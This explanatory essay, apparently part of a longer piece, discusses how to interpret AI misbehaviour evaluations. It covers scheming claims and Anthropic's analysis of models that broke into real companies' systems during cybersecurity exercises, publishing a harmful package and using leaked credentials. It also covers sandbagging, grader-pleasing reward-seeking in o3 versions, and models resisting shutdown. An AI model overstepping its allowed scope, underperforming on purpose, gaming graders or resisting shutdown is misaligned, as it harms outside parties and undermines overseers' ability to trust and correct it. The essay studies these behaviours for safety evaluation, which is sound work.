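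One researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies welcomed the call for controls but thought that only some claims need them. A claim that models tend to scheme needs a control, because a prompt can produce almost any tendency, but one clear case of blackmail is enough to disprove a developer's promise that a model never blackmails people, however contrived the scenario. The researcher also defended describing models as having beliefs and desires. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose roles reveal little about the person playing them. The researcher replied that users mostly deal with one role, the default assistant, so its apparent desires matter even if the underlying model has none.

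Others argue that scheming would be so dangerous that researchers should accept weak evidence of it. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of a risk shouldn't change how anyone reads the data, and that claims which later prove wrong would damage the field. OpenAI worded its findings carefully in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), reporting behaviour "consistent with scheming" in controlled tests. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* warns against reporting a single rate of scheming on its own, because a person has to read the transcripts to find the errors in cheap automatic measures.

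### When the agent believes that nothing is real

A false belief excuses an agent only if the agent would have acted differently had it known the truth. In September 2026, Anthropic applied this test to four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

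When Anthropic published its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in July, it regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September it judged the behaviour misaligned and said it should not have relied on the models' own statements about what they believed.

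The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package in a public repository and then used leaked credentials to enter a real company's database. Anthropic first asked whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real. Researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly concluded that the systems were real only three times, or after about one in every 100 actions.

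The researchers then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, changing some of the evidence. When there were stronger signs that the system was real, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%, so its stated belief had little influence on its actions.

Telling the model in a single line that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated route instead. So the model's belief that it was in a simulation mattered, but only certainty that the system was real changed its course. Anthropic accuses the model of recklessness, which doesn't require it to have known that the target was real. An agent that sees even a 5% chance of harming an outside company has good reason to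 stop and check. When researchers asked the model why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew its doubts in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Clearer instructions would have helped, though not reliably. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. In this case, the missing instruction contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it.

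Two other models continued for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. The model engaged with the target in 69% of replays, and in 67% when given further proof that the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

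An internal research model's task became impossible when the test environment shut down the machine it was assigned to target. In replays from that point, Anthropic told the model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, and the model gave up within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times during the real incident, but a fault in the harness blocked the command, so Anthropic is less concerned about that case. The test created the pressure to finish an impossible task, but neither model had to respond by attacking strangers' systems.

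Judging the models misaligned doesn't absolve the people who built the tests. Anthropic itself believes that the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. Fund analysts hold each party responsible for what it could have decided differently, and by that rule both the operators and the models are responsible here.

The replays are imperfect evidence because they start from transcripts that already contain harmful actions, and a model may continue the pattern. Anthropic also built a new simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models did so only after saying that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Their actions could reflect either recklessness or a correct judgment that they were being tested.

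### Weakness and good conduct that mislead

The opposite errors are harder to notice because nothing seems to have gone wrong. One is mistaking deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) for inability. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model scored lower when it had learned that its developers would not deploy it if it answered more than half of the questions correctly.

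Comparing scores with and without the warning reveals hidden ability because an incapable model would score about the same either way. If a model gets 80% of the questions right without the warning and 48% with it, then, apart from random variation, it deliberately missed at least 32% of the questions despite being able to answer them. Similar scores don't rule out hidden ability, since the model may infer a penalty even without the warning. Better prompts and tools may also fail to reveal the ability if the model is withholding answers on purpose.

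An unusually low score can also reveal sandbagging. Random guessing on 100 questions with four options each gives about 25 right answers, with a standard error of 4.3. A model that gets only five right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, unless there is a mechanical fault, such as a grader that reads option A as option B. The log may show which explanation is right, but the model's reasoning doesn't always match what it does. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which o3 considered underperforming on a capability test and then answered honestly.

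The other error is to credit an agent for good conduct when it had no opportunity to misbehave. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope, so its earlier tests did not reveal behaviour this serious. Evaluators can partly guard against this error by counting opportunities instead of runs. If an agent behaves well in 1,000 runs but only 20 of them offered a real temptation, its rate of misconduct when tempted could still be as high as 14%, rather than the 0.3% calculated from all 1,000 runs.

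A model's good behaviour may also depend on what it thinks its grader rewards. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and the model may learn to seek the grader's approval instead of doing what its developers want. Both aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

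The models were unfinished versions of o3, taken from a training run without any safety training:

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 |

An evaluator who saw only the later version with the second set of documents would have seen the model keep its promise 91% of the time. The same model broke its promise in most runs once it expected the grader to reward breaking it. Højmark and colleagues put the claims in training documents instead of the prompt because a capable model might recognise a stated preference as a test. As a side effect, both sets of documents lowered the earlier version's rate of broken promises, probably by drawing attention to honesty, so the gap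 between the two copies is more informative than either rate.

These results may not carry over to the released o3, which did receive safety training, but they support Palisade's suspicion that reinforcement learning can make models put a rewarded task ahead of other people's wishes. They also make behavioral tests less informative. Tests have graders, as training does, and a model that seeks approval will behave well if it correctly predicts what the grader will reward.

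### What each explanation predicts

An evaluator can often separate these explanations by changing the test and running it again. The table gives the result to expect if only one explanation applies. Lifting the restriction means removing whatever blocks the agent, such as by letting it finish the task before the shutdown. Raising the stakes means increasing what the agent itself could lose.

| Explanation | Clarify the instructions | Lift the restriction | Raise the stakes |
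|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking from conflicting instructions or unclear priority | stops | stops | no change |
| Rule-breaking because the task is impossible within the rules | continues, unless the agent may give up | stops | no change |
| Rule-breaking from a belief that the setting is simulated | stops once the agent knows it is real | no change | no change |
| Rule-breaking from plain error | falls if the wording caused the error | no consistent change | no change |
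| Rule-breaking as role-play | may continue | may continue | increases if the story becomes more dramatic |
| Rule-breaking to stay in operation | may continue | continues, even after the task is finished | increases |
| Rule-breaking to please the grader | follows whatever the grader seems to reward | depends on the grader | depends on the grader |
| Low score from incapacity | no change | no change | no change |
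| Low score from deliberate underperformance | rises if the agent believes that a high score is safe | rises if the restriction punished high scores | falls if a high score becomes more costly |
| Good conduct from lack of opportunity | no change | misconduct appears | no change |

An agent that is role-playing and one that is driven to stay in operation would behave in nearly the same way. Zhang and colleagues vary the severity of a scenario's consequences separately from how dramatically it describes them, which can help distinguish the two motives. Lowering the severity was the only change that reduced the cases in which agents cited their own fate, while four other changes reduced the cases in which they cited the task. This suggests that both motives influence the agents, although a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

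Real cases also mix several causes. Claude Mythos 5 faced unclear scope, it said it was in a simulation, and it may have had no permitted solution, so no single row describes its case. A result of "no change" is also weak evidence when the behaviour has already stopped. For example, Google DeepMind raised the stakes for models that were already complying in every run.

### Compared with what?

Roll showed that a fund manager's apparent skill depends on the index chosen for comparison, and a verdict of misalignment similarly depends on the evaluator's reference point. In Google DeepMind's original scenario, Gemini failed to comply at once in 93% of runs. If the standard is perfect obedience, all of those failures count against the model. If the evaluator adds the instructions one step at a time, as Holbrook did with imaginary funds, an advance warning lowers the failure rate by 77 percentage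 points, to 16%, and the clearest prompt lowers it to zero. An evaluator who uses clear instructions as the reference, or a scenario with no conflict between the task and the shutdown, therefore has no failures left to attribute to a survival drive.

The models that resisted look worse when compared with other models given the same instructions. In Schlatter and colleagues' tests, Claude 4 Opus and Grok 3 never resisted, even without an instruction to allow shutdown. Unclear instructions explain why o3 resisted in one version of the test and not in another, but they can't explain why o3 resisted and Claude 4 Opus did not, so the behaviour depended on both the instructions and the model. Anthropic made a similar comparison by giving other models the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident up to the decisive moment. Claude Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, and the other models did so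 in at least half.

The evaluator could also test human volunteers with the same brief. Two commenters on Google DeepMind's report disagreed about what people would do. One compared the scenario to a maths quiz in which the organiser has told you to let go of your pen if someone comes to take it, and thought that hiding the pen would be strange. The other, one of the investigators, compared it to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and thought many players would assume that getting around the announcement was the real puzzle. If a third of the volunteers tried to save their answers before the computer shut down, Gemini's 16% after a warning would look ordinary. That would be evidence against a special drive in the model, but an operator who needs a dependable off switch would still have to fix the problem.
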